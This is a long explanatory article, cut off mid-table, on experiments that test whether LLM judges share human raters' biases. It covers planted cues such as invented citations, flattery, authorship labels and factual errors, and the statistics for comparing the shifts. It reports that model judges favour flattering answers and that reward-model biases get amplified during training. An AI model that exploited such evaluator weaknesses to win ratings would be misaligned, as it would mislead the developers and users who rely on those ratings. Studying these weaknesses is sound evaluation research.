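# Bias experiments that give human raters and AI judges the same answers

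## Human raters, model judges and the question of shared bias

Many of the things people ask large language models to write, such as summaries, advice or legal memos, have no answer key, so a rater has to judge how good the answer is. For years the ratings that counted came from people, but now they often come from another language model, and anyone who relies on them has reason to ask whether the model shares human raters' weaknesses. To test this, researchers add something to an answer that shouldn't affect its rating, such as an invented citation, show the same material to people and models, and compare how much each group's ratings change.

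### Who rates the answers

Raters either score one answer, sometimes item by item against a written checklist (a rubric), or read two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

Many human raters are crowd workers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms such as Prolific and usually have no expertise in the subject. In a typical arrangement, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* to label TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, gave them a qualification test and kept six. Where several workers had labelled a comment, the researchers used the majority label. Labelling comments is a different job from rating answers, but studies recruit and test workers, and combine their judgements, in much the same way for both.

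Experts are slower and more expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real professional work, covers 44 occupations. People from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices. The study values their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment.

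A model judge is a language model that is given a question, one or more answers and some criteria, and asked for a score or a choice. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that capable models could rate answers at scale but showed systematic biases. *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time in that study, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. If model verdicts are about as good as human ones, the choice between them depends on price and speed. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) put the cost of marking up 1,000 machine-written texts at about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The workers needed about two minutes per text, roughly ten times as long as the commercial models. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents per human label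 and a tenth of a cent per label from GPT-5.2.

These cost figures are probably imprecise for both human raters and models. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a nominal crowd price of $40.98 per 100 examples rose to $93.33 once the researchers excluded unusable workers. They gave no figure for the models because they thought any number would mislead. Still, the gap is around a hundredfold, so the estimates could be well off and models would still be cheaper. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues point out that researchers once praised Amazon's crowd-work platform, Mechanical Turk, as cheap and scalable, as they now praise AI judges, and that the quality of its data later declined.

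### Where the ratings go

Some ratings feed public leaderboards. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly LMArena or Chatbot Arena), visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The site converts votes into Elo points. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), reported a mid-October top ten that ranged from 1525 to 1494 points, and noted that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than ability. On the usual Elo formula, a 31-point lead means winning about 54 votes in 100. A stylistic habit that attracts four or five extra votes in a hundred could therefore, all else equal, move a model from tenth place to first.

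Other ratings go into training, and here bias does more damage. Developers collect many pairs of answers along with the rater's choice in each pair, and use them to train a reward model, a model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard link between the numbers and the choices:

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

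Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two answers and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that the rater picks the first answer about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust a language model so that its answers earn high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state what this adjustment approximates:

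$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

After training, the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward $r$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. If two equally good answers were equally likely before training, but an irrelevant feature raises the reward of one by $\delta$, the trained model gives that answer $e^{\beta\delta}$ times as often as the other. That is 2.7 times as often when $\beta\delta = 1$ and 20 times when $\beta\delta = 3$, so a rater's mild bias can become a strong bias in the trained model.

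Something similar may happen with leaderboard votes. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes an experiment in which training a model on more leaderboard data raised its rank there, while its results on outside benchmarks fell slightly. LMArena disputes the study's claims.

Model judges are also part of this loop. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labeled preference pairs under nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators. According to *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), Meta used an earlier version of Llama 3 to select the best answers for training the next version.

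### What counts as bias

In these experiments, bias means that raters respond to a cue that should not affect their judgment. Researchers plant the cue in an answer or beside it, and also show raters the same material without the cue as a control. The shift is the difference between the two conditions in how often raters choose the answer, or in the score they give it.

It is not always obvious whether a cue should count. Suppose someone asks whether boiling tap water removes lead, and two answers correctly say that it doesn't, because boiling kills germs but leaves the metal behind. One of them also cites a source. If the source is a health agency's page that supports the claim, a rater who prefers the sourced answer is responding to evidence, since the reader can now check the claim. If the source is "Marlowe, T. (2017), *Domestic Water Chemistry*, p. 88", and no such book exists, the citation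 adds nothing and should arguably lower the answer's score. A rater who can't look things up sees little difference between the two citations, and rewarding both may even be a sensible rule of thumb if most citations the rater meets are genuine. The experimenters know that the book is invented, so they can call the rater's response to it a bias, a word that here describes the verdict and doesn't imply that the rater was careless.

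Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of cue in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They add a citation of an invented arithmetic textbook to what they treat as the weaker of two answers about vectors, and count the model judge as biased if its verdict changes. The definition is reversed for factual errors, which should affect the verdict, so a judge is at fault if it doesn't respond to them.

Noise is different from bias. A person may rate the same answer differently on two days, and a model judge may too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Ye and colleagues therefore also repeat the comparison with nothing altered, to see how often the verdict changes anyway. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) writes a rater's estimate as the true value plus systematic bias plus an error that averages out to zero. Only the last term shrinks as ratings accumulate. With 100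 independent ratings, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, but a bias of 8 points doesn't shrink. This matters more with model judges because extra ratings cost almost nothing. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from correcting the bias, which requires a limited set of human labels.

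General severity is not a bias in this sense either. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven recent models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. Every model was harsher than the teaching assistants on average, by 6 points out of 100 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 48 (GPT-6 Sol). The study's table labels this gap "bias", but no one had planted a cue, and taking the same number of points off every project doesn't change the ranking. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, since the models had a slightly different rubric and no report of what happened when the students' code ran.

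Taste is hard to separate from bias. A reader may prefer bullet points because they find them easier to follow, and a leaderboard is meant to record preferences of that kind. In a test of medical accuracy, the same preference would be a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) included a small human study to examine whether its model judges' preference for formatted text might reflect a real gain in readability.

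In GDPval, experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, three experts agreed 99.8% of the time, probably because they checked computed values and required fields, while the GDPval experts judged which piece of work was better overall. Two raters can disagree often without either responding to an irrelevant cue, and they can agree perfectly because both were fooled by the same invented book. An agreement rate, such as the 66% between GDPval's automated grader and its human experts, therefore cannot show whether the two share a bias. Testing for that requires planting the cue in the answers they judge.

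### What a comparison can find

Suppose that people and a model judge each choose a given answer half the time without the invented citation. The table shows made-up figures for how often they might choose it with the citation.

| Result | People choose it | Model judge chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model matches the human bias | 62% | 63% |
| The model exceeds it | 62% | 80% |
| The model avoids it | 62% | 51% |
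| The model shows a bias that people lack | 50% | 70% |

Real results will not always fit these rows. A model judge might shift half as much as people do, or in the opposite direction. A result of 51% from a small sample is weak evidence for "avoids", because a true figure of 58% could easily produce it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a real case. For each of five features, among them flattery, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so flattery did not sway them overall. The three model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, which puts them in the last row of the table. With 100 pairs the human figure could be off by about 10 points, though that is too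 little to close the gap. These are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. (Chen and colleagues published a related study in 2024, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, on which this account does not draw.)

The same experiment included four reward models, which chose the flattering version about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of individual pairs. Because similar overall rates can hide such disagreement, a comparison needs to include both the overall rate and the rate of agreement on individual pairs.

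Whether a gap between human raters and model judges is welcome depends on what the ratings are for. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, note that such a gap can reflect a fault in the model, a harmless difference or a fault in the people. A model judge that avoids a human bias will be worse at predicting how users vote, but the same gap is welcome if the aim is to find out which answer is correct. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that removing a preference from a model judge can push its ratings further from people's if they share that preference.

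### Matching and inheriting

If people and a model judge both favour answers with invented citations, this does not establish that the model learned the habit from people, through the text they wrote or the ratings they gave. Both might follow the rule of thumb that citations are usually genuine, which the model could have learned from the statistics of real citations rather than from people's credulity. If their biases don't match, the model may still have learned a bias from people that later training exaggerated or suppressed.

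Maia Polo and colleagues found that six model judges departed from human ratings in similar ways, and suggested that the judges had inherited common biases from similar training data and procedures. That may well be right, but they did not test it by varying any judge's training. They also caution that their estimates describe associations, not causal effects.

Testing whether a bias is inherited requires changing its supposed source and holding everything else fixed. Christian and colleagues did this by training reward models on top of two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". Since the ratings were identical, the difference had to come from the underlying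 language models. The experiment measured only values expressed in single words, so it doesn't show where a weakness for invented citations comes from. But it does show that a reward model isn't simply a copy of the people who supplied its ratings.

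## How the experiments are built and scored

Suppose researchers want to know whether the invented Marlowe citation sways people and a model judge equally. They add the citation to one of two correct answers about lead in tap water. They can then easily produce a difference between people and the model that has little to do with the citation, for instance by instructing the two differently or by counting the model's repeated verdicts as if each came from a new rater.

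### Choosing the answers and planting the cue

The two answers should be close in quality. If one is plainly wrong, most raters will reject it with or without a citation, and the experiment will show little bias even if a citation would sway the same raters when the answers were closer in quality. A choice rate near 50% without the citation leaves the most room for the rate to move in either direction.

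In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same thirty styles. Raters read a human and an AI version and chose the one that better matched the style. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 15 language models answer 50 questions and paired every model's answer to each question with every other model's, which made 5,250 pairs. *Judging the Judges* includes 50 pairs in which both answers are the same text. An unbiased judge should call those a tie, so a consistent preference for the first or second copy can only come from its position.

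Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, planted cues both beside answers and in them, and they write the definition of bias as a formula. If $x$ is a question with an answer, $s(x)$ is the score it receives, and $T$ is a change that keeps the facts and the logic of the answer intact, then an unbiased judge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions and runs. Four of the seven cues leave the answer itself unchanged. These are a prefix such as "GPT-4:", a note that "92% of reviewers found this helpful", a claim of careful revision, and a remark about the author's social identity. For the other three, a language model edits the answer to lengthen it, change its tone or insert a citation.

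Edited answers need checking because the editing model may also correct an error or make a sentence clearer, and raters who then prefer the new version are responding to quality. Xu and colleagues had people rate the longer and the differently toned versions and found that perceived quality did not fall, but they did not check the versions with inserted citations. Editing can also fail. For *Judging the Judges*, a model expanded 50 answers without adding facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178, but 16 of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals, so the author then had to score each verdict by which answer was actually longer.

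Attached cues can also signal more than one thing. The labels in Haverals and Martin's main experiment were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so they contrasted a famous author with a product and "written" with "generated". They reran the experiment with plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") and with one that described the AI as award-winning, and found the same pattern. These reruns tested only models, so Queneau's fame may still explain part of the labels' effect on people.

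GPT-4's versions had a more varied vocabulary than Queneau's in 26 of the 30 styles, which may affect which version raters like. But the same two texts appear under every label, so a fixed difference between them can't explain why the choice rate changes when only the label changes.

### Controls and the order of the answers

Besides the control without the cue, some experiments include a condition with the cue on the other answer. Haverals and Martin showed one group of raters no authorship information, another group correct labels, and a third group swapped labels. They measure bias as the choice rate under swapped labels minus the rate under correct labels, which includes both the gain from a "human" label and the loss from an "AI" label. If the favorable label adds 7 points and the unfavorable one removes 7, this measure gives 14, while a comparison with the unlabeled control would give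 7. Readers therefore need to check which conditions each study subtracted before comparing shifts between studies.

A cue also adds words, so a control without added words can't show whether raters respond to the claim or to the extra attention that one answer gets. Koo and colleagues told raters in one test that 85% of people believed one system's answer was better, and in another that one system likes to eat apples and oranges. They treat these as separate biases, but the remark about fruit also works as a control for the majority claim, since it singles out an answer without recommending it.

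Experiments also need to balance the order of the answers. In 95% of Koo and colleagues' comparisons, Baize, a small model from 2023, chose whichever answer came second, in both orders. If the cued answer had always come second, Baize would have appeared to follow almost any cue. Researchers avoid this by placing the cued answer first in half of the comparisons. They can randomize the order for each person, as Haverals and Martin did, or run a model on both orders of every pair, as Koo and colleagues did. The formatting test in *Judging the Judges* originally put the formatted text first every time. The author later added a copy of all 50 pairs in reverse order and averaged the two sets.

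### Who sees which version

Each human rater usually sees only one condition. Someone who reads the two answers about lead, then reads them again ten minutes later with a citation added to one, will probably notice the change and guess what the experiment is testing. They may then repeat their first choice to appear consistent, or discount the citation because it looks like a trick. Either way, the experiment no longer measures how a citation affects a reader who isn't thinking about it.

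Haverals and Martin therefore assigned each of 556 participants at random to one of the three conditions. The instructions for the unlabeled condition never mentioned AI, and the researchers skipped a background question about AI writing tools for those participants. Splitting participants this way makes the results less precise. Each person judged five of the thirty styles, so about 31 people judged each style in each condition. A choice rate from 31 people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so results for single styles are mostly noise.

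Each call to a model carries nothing over from earlier calls, so the same model can judge every condition. All 13 model judges in the main experiment therefore rated all thirty styles with no labels, correct labels and swapped labels. This lets the researchers compare one judge's ratings of the same pair across conditions, without relying on two groups of judges being alike.

Koo and colleagues used a different design for their human raters. For each cue, 75 crowd workers each judged 15 pairs twice, with the cue on one answer the first time and on the other the second. Workers who saw the same majority claim thirty times in a row may well have learned to ignore it, which would make the measured human shift too small. Repetition could also have made them more likely to follow it, and the design can't distinguish the two effects.

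### When the same text is a different task

People and models can see the same text and still do different tasks. Haverals and Martin gave both the same task description and reference story, but people only picked a version, while the models also wrote a short reason for their choice. The models wrote the reason after choosing, so its wording can't have influenced the choice, though the prompt asked for a reason from the start.

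Asking for reasoning before the verdict can matter a lot. *Judging the Judges* uses a signed score,

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers the other answer})$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and leaves room for ties. With the longer answer as the target, GPT-4o scored −0.04 under a short prompt and +0.26 when it had to reason step by step first. The test had only 50 pairs, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, it means that "GPT-4o's length bias" depends on the prompt, and that a comparison with people depends on which prompt the researchers chose.

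People also work for pay and within time limits, which gives them a reason to hurry that a model doesn't have. Koo and colleagues paid $2.50 for thirty comparisons, so a worker who spent a minute on each would have earned $5 an hour, which is a reason to skim. Haverals and Martin paid about $16 an hour, and their participants took a median of nearly 17 minutes over seven comparisons. Participants without labels took about 116 seconds to decide and those with labels took about 90, so some people probably used the label as a shortcut.

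Whether a tie is allowed also affects the results. Koo and colleagues made raters choose one of the two answers. When they let models declare a tie, Vicuna did so in 99% of comparisons and Alpaca in 95%, while GPT-4 did so in 1%. If people had to choose but Vicuna could declare a tie, Vicuna would look almost immune to any cue.

A pair also makes some cues more visible, because the rater sees "human" right next to "AI". A rater who scores one answer at a time has to compare it with an internal standard and may not think about the label. Xu and colleagues used single answers, scored from 1 to 10. In this design, the shift is the difference between two average scores. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation of the scores (Cohen's $d$), because a half-point drop means more from a judge whose scores all lie between 7 and 9 than from one who uses the whole scale.

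### Measuring a shift

For pairs, the shift is $p_1 - p_0$, the choice rate with the cue minus the rate without it. Percentage points are easy to understand, but they don't show the starting rate. A move from 50% to 60% is a shift of 10 points and a move from 85% to 93% is a shift of 8, but the second move cuts the choices that went the other way by more than half, from 15% to 7%.

The odds ratio takes the starting level into account:

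$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that the cue had no effect. Moving from 50% to 60% gives 1.5, and moving from 85% to 93% gives 2.3, so the rater with the smaller shift in percentage points has the larger odds ratio. Both measures are valid, but when people and models start from different rates, a claim that a model "exceeds" people can depend on which one is used.

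Cohen's $h$ is a third option:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. It also makes the sampling error of each term about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at any rate, which makes $h$ convenient for comparing shifts that start at different levels. By Cohen's rough convention, an $h$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Haverals and Martin report all three measures.

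Some experiments use Elo ratings, the system from chess behind the leaderboard figures in the previous section. Each version of an answer (correct, correct but short, wrong but long) counts as a player and each comparison as a match. The expected share of wins for player A against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each match the rating moves toward the result, $R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. The curve that gives $E_A$ is the same one that links reward-model scores to choices, but in different units, and one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. Because each update depends on the ratings at that moment, the final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the matches, so researchers often shuffle the order many times and average the results.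 Elo is useful for ranking several versions at once, but less useful for comparing people with models, because a rating only has meaning relative to the other players and the raters who judged them.

To see these measures together, suppose researchers collect 200 judgments from people and 200 from a model judge in each of two conditions, and that, for now, all 800 are independent.

| | Chosen with the citation | Chosen without it | Shift | Cohen's $h$ | Odds ratio | Shift in Elo points |
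| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 0.16 | 1.38 | 56 |
| Model judge | 70% | 48% | 22 points | 0.45 | 2.53 | 161 |

The Elo column is $400\log_{10}$ of the odds ratio. The model moved more on every measure here, and such agreement between measures is expected when both groups start near 50%.

### Comparing two shifts

Each shift has a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

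For people this is 5.0 points and for the model 4.8. The human shift of 8 points is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.11, and the model's 22 points are 4.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value far below 0.001. (The p-value is the chance of a shift at least this large if the cue had no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

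A significant shift for the model and a non-significant one for people don't establish that the citation sways only the model. Suppose the model had instead chosen the cued answer 58% of the time, against 48% without the citation. Its shift of 10 points would fall just inside the significance threshold (p = 0.044), while the human shift of 8 points would still fall just outside it. But the gap between the two shifts would be only 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to 16, so the data wouldn't show which of the two is more biased.

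The right test is of the gap itself. Since the two shifts come from different raters, their errors add as squares:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{5.0^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.9$$

In the original example, the gap is $22 - 8 = 14$ points, and the 95% interval is $14 \pm 1.96 \times 6.9$, or about 0.5 to 27.5. This is some evidence that the model is more biased than people, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 1,500 judgments per condition from each group.

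Statisticians call this an interaction test, because it asks whether the effect of one thing (the cue) depends on another (who is rating). The usual version is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 CM$$

Here $C$ is 1 when the cue is present and $M$ is 1 when the rater is a model. $\beta_3$ measures how much more the cue shifts the model's answers than it shifts people's, and $e^{\beta_3}$ is the ratio of the two odds ratios. In the example, this ratio is $2.53/1.38 \approx 1.83$, with a 95% interval from about 1.04 to 3.2. Haverals and Martin used a test of this kind across their three conditions and found a clear interaction.

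When a study tries many cues and many models, some results will be significant by luck. With 20 tests of cues that do nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the tests are independent. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The choice of test can also change which results are significant. In *Judging the Judges*, a step-by-step prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people, and the improvement was significant after correction in a regression ($p = 0.0009$) but not in a simpler paired test on the same data ($p = 0.004$).

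### Paired judgments

If a model judges the same 200 pairs with and without the citation, the researchers can see which verdicts changed, and the formula for separate groups throws that information away. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model chooses the answer only when it carries the citation, and $c$ the number in which it chooses the answer only when the citation is absent. The shift is then

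$$p_1 - p_0 = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

and McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would allow:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If $b = 54$ and $c = 10$, the shift is still 22 points. The statistic is 28.9, above the 3.84 needed for significance, and the standard error of the shift falls from 4.8 points to 3.7. The standard error of the gap between the model and people falls less, from 6.9 to 6.2, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the people.

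### Showing that a bias is absent

A shift that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. *Judging the Judges* estimates that 400 paired judgments can reliably reveal a change of about 4 to 5 points, and warns against treating smaller, non-significant differences as evidence of no effect.

To claim that a model avoids a bias, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the largest shift they would still consider negligible, then compute a 90% interval for the shift and check whether it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end. Suppose the model chooses the answer 51% of the time with the citation and 50% without, with 200 judgments in each condition, and the margin is 5 points. The interval runs from about −7 to 9 points, so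 the test does not establish equivalence, even though the observed shift is only 1 point.

If the true shift is exactly zero, researchers need about 1,700 independent judgments per condition for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points. With paired judgments from a model, about 340 pairs are enough if the verdict changes in only a tenth of them.

Researchers have to choose the margin based on how the ratings will be used, and they have to do so before seeing the data, or they could pick one that fits the result. A margin of 5 points is too wide for a leaderboard where a lead of four or five votes in a hundred separates first place from tenth. Narrowing it to 2 points would raise the number of judgments needed from 1,700 to about 10,700.

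The same logic applies to a claim that a model matches people, because a non-significant gap between their shifts doesn't establish a match. The test needs a margin for the gap, and it takes about twice as many judgments per condition from each group because the gap combines the errors of two shifts.

### Careless raters

Some crowd workers click without reading. Suppose a share $q$ of the human answers are coin flips and the rest are genuine. A coin flip picks the cued answer half the time in either condition, so the observed choice rates are

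$$p_1^{\text{obs}} = (1-q)\,p_1 + \frac{q}{2}, \qquad p_0^{\text{obs}} = (1-q)\,p_0 + \frac{q}{2}$$

The $q/2$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$p_1^{\text{obs}} - p_0^{\text{obs}} = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

If a fifth of the human answers are coin flips, the observed shift is four fifths of the true one, and people look less biased than they are. In the worked example, a human shift of 8 points would then reflect a true shift of 10 among the people who were paying attention. The gap to the model would fall from 14 points to 12, and its 95% interval would widen to about −3 to 27, because dividing by 0.8 also magnifies the sampling error. That interval includes zero, so the experiment would no longer show that the model is more biased. A fifth is a plausible share for a badly screened crowd, given that in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* the cost of usable labels more than doubled once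 the researchers dropped unusable workers. About 64% of the human answers would have to be coin flips to explain the whole gap.

Attention checks remove only some of the participants who guess. Haverals and Martin gave each participant two checks and excluded the 22 people who failed both. A person who guesses has a one-in-four chance of failing both. If all 22 were guessing, there were probably about 88 guessers to begin with, and 66 of them remained among the 556 participants, or 12%. The true human shift would then be about 14% larger than the reported one, still far smaller than the models' shift in that study. This estimate is rough, since some of the 22 may have read everything else carefully.

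Carelessness can also work the other way. A worker who doesn't read the answers but does glance at the label may simply pick whatever the label favors. If a share $r$ of answers come from such workers, who flip a coin when there is no cue, the observed shift is

$$(1-q-r)(p_1-p_0) + \frac{r}{2}$$

If the true shift is 10 points, and 10% of answers come from label-followers and none from coin flippers, the observed shift is 14 points. Attention checks may not catch label-followers, and it is debatable whether their behavior is noise or part of the bias under study. If real users of the ratings skim in the same way, it is arguably part of the bias.

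Models can also be careless in this sense. When the order of the answers is balanced, a model that always picks the first answer behaves exactly like a rater with $q = 1$. Its cue shift is zero, so it would appear to avoid every bias in the experiment except position bias. A shift near zero therefore means little unless the model can also tell good answers from bad ones. *Judging the Judges* tests this ability with 25 pairs in which one answer is a cut-down version of the other. All five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

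Finally, the effect of noise depends on how researchers count. For the majority claim and the irrelevant remark, Koo and colleagues give 25% as the score of a rater who chooses at random. This figure assumes that a pair counts as biased only when the rater sides with the cue in both arrangements. A careful rater who ignores the cue then scores zero, because a stable preference can agree with the cue in only one arrangement. Noise therefore makes a rater look more biased, and a rater can score 25% without being influenced by the cue. Subtracting the pairs in which the rater went against the cue both times corrects for this, because a random rater produces equal numbers of both on average. The result is again $(b-c)/n$.

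### Repeated runs are not extra raters

The worked example assumed 200 independent judgments per condition. Two hundred people who each judge one pair come close to that. For a model, 200 judgments might mean 200 different questions, or 10 questions run 20 times each, and these are worth very different amounts. When judgments come in clusters of $m$ and those within a cluster correlate at $\rho$, the effective sample size is

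$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 runs on each of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same question, the 200 judgments give about as much information as 12 independent ones. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model tends to judge those 10 questions, but almost no information about how it would judge others.

Haverals and Martin ran each model three times on each comparison and report an average consistency score of 0.78. If that score is treated as a correlation, which is only roughly right, three runs carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Their 13 models and 30 styles make 390 combinations per condition, and running each three times gave about 1,163 valid answers. Their confidence intervals for the models' choice rates are about 3 points either way, which is what the simple formula gives for 1,163 independent answers.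 With 390 independent answers, the intervals would be about 5 points either way. Their main finding is large enough to hold up with the wider intervals, but a smaller one might not have.

Koo and colleagues' p-values are the most extreme example of this problem. One p-value in their test for position bias is about $5 \times 10^{-304}$, and they attribute such small values to their large sample. But the 5,250 pairs come from only 750 answers to 50 questions. Each answer appears in 14 pairs, so one strange answer affects 14 comparisons. The bias may well be real, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it and doesn't measure its size.

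Claims about model judges in general raise a further difficulty. Suppose the 200 judgments per condition come from four models with 50 questions each, and the models' shifts are 2, 10, 28 and 48 points. The average is 22, as before. But if the models are treated as a sample of all model judges, the sample size is four, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about −11 to 55. We can conclude from the data that two of these models are strongly biased, but we can learn very little from them about a fifth. The effective sample size may be even smaller than four, because Maia Polo and colleagues found that model judges departed from human ratings in similar ways.

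Human data have clusters too, because one person usually judges several pairs and many people judge the same pair. The standard remedy is to add a term for each rater and each question to the regression:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 CM + u_i + v_j$$

The term $u_i$ allows rater $i$ to favor one side more than others do, and $v_j$ does the same for question $j$. *Judging the Judges* uses a model with a term for each question, fitted separately for each judge. When people are compared with models, the regression should ideally also include a separate response to the cue for each rater. Otherwise, a few very biased models will count as evidence about all of them. Estimating how much that response varies takes many raters. Several hundred crowd workers are plenty, but with only three or four models, it makes more sense to report each one separately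 and compare it with the human shift.

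## Answers with factual errors or bad grammar

A factual error should lower an answer's rating, so some experiments plant errors in answers to measure how much human raters and AI judges mark them down, and whether they penalize brevity or clumsy English more. Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* with crowd workers, a better-educated group of people and two model judges. The models are long out of date, but few later experiments have given people and models the same errors on this scale.

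### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji started from 80 questions that other researchers had written for comparing chatbots. They dropped those on coding, mathematics, estimation, role play and creative writing, which require expertise or taste, and kept 40 that most adults could follow. For each question, GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer: a correct one, one with a single minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, one with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and one with the grammatical errors of an intermediate learner. It wrote each kind at about 100 words and at about 50, making 12 versions per question. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited it where necessary.

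One question asks for the most effective ways to deal with stress. The correct answer recommends exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep and relaxation. The version with minor errors advises sleeping for 10 hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommends 10 cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's answer gives sound advice in bad English ("get with plenty sleep"). Readers can reject the coffee advice without looking anything up, but they can't tell from the text that John Zen is made up.

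Twelve versions form 66 pairs, which make 5,280 comparisons when shown in both orders for 40 questions. A pool of 377 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk gave one verdict per comparison. All had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers properly, so the delay can't have guaranteed careful reading. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged only 200 of the comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They held master's degrees or higher from English-speaking countries, so they were educated readers rather than specialists in the subject matter. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all 5,280 comparisons and had to explain their evaluation before choosing. All raters could declare a tie.

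GPT-4 had written the answers, and Wu and Aji worried that it might favor them, so they added Claude-1 as a judge, but I think there is a bigger problem.

GPT-4 also had to list each error it planted and explain why it was wrong, so it could recognize nearly all of them. This gave GPT-4 an advantage over the human raters.

### What an error costs

Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which the formula in the previous section converts into win chances. The table shows how often the long correct answer should beat each alternative, counting a tie as half a win. All the alternatives are long except the last. The ratings are based on all 12 versions together, so the actual results for any one pair may differ somewhat.

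| Long correct answer against | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minor error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
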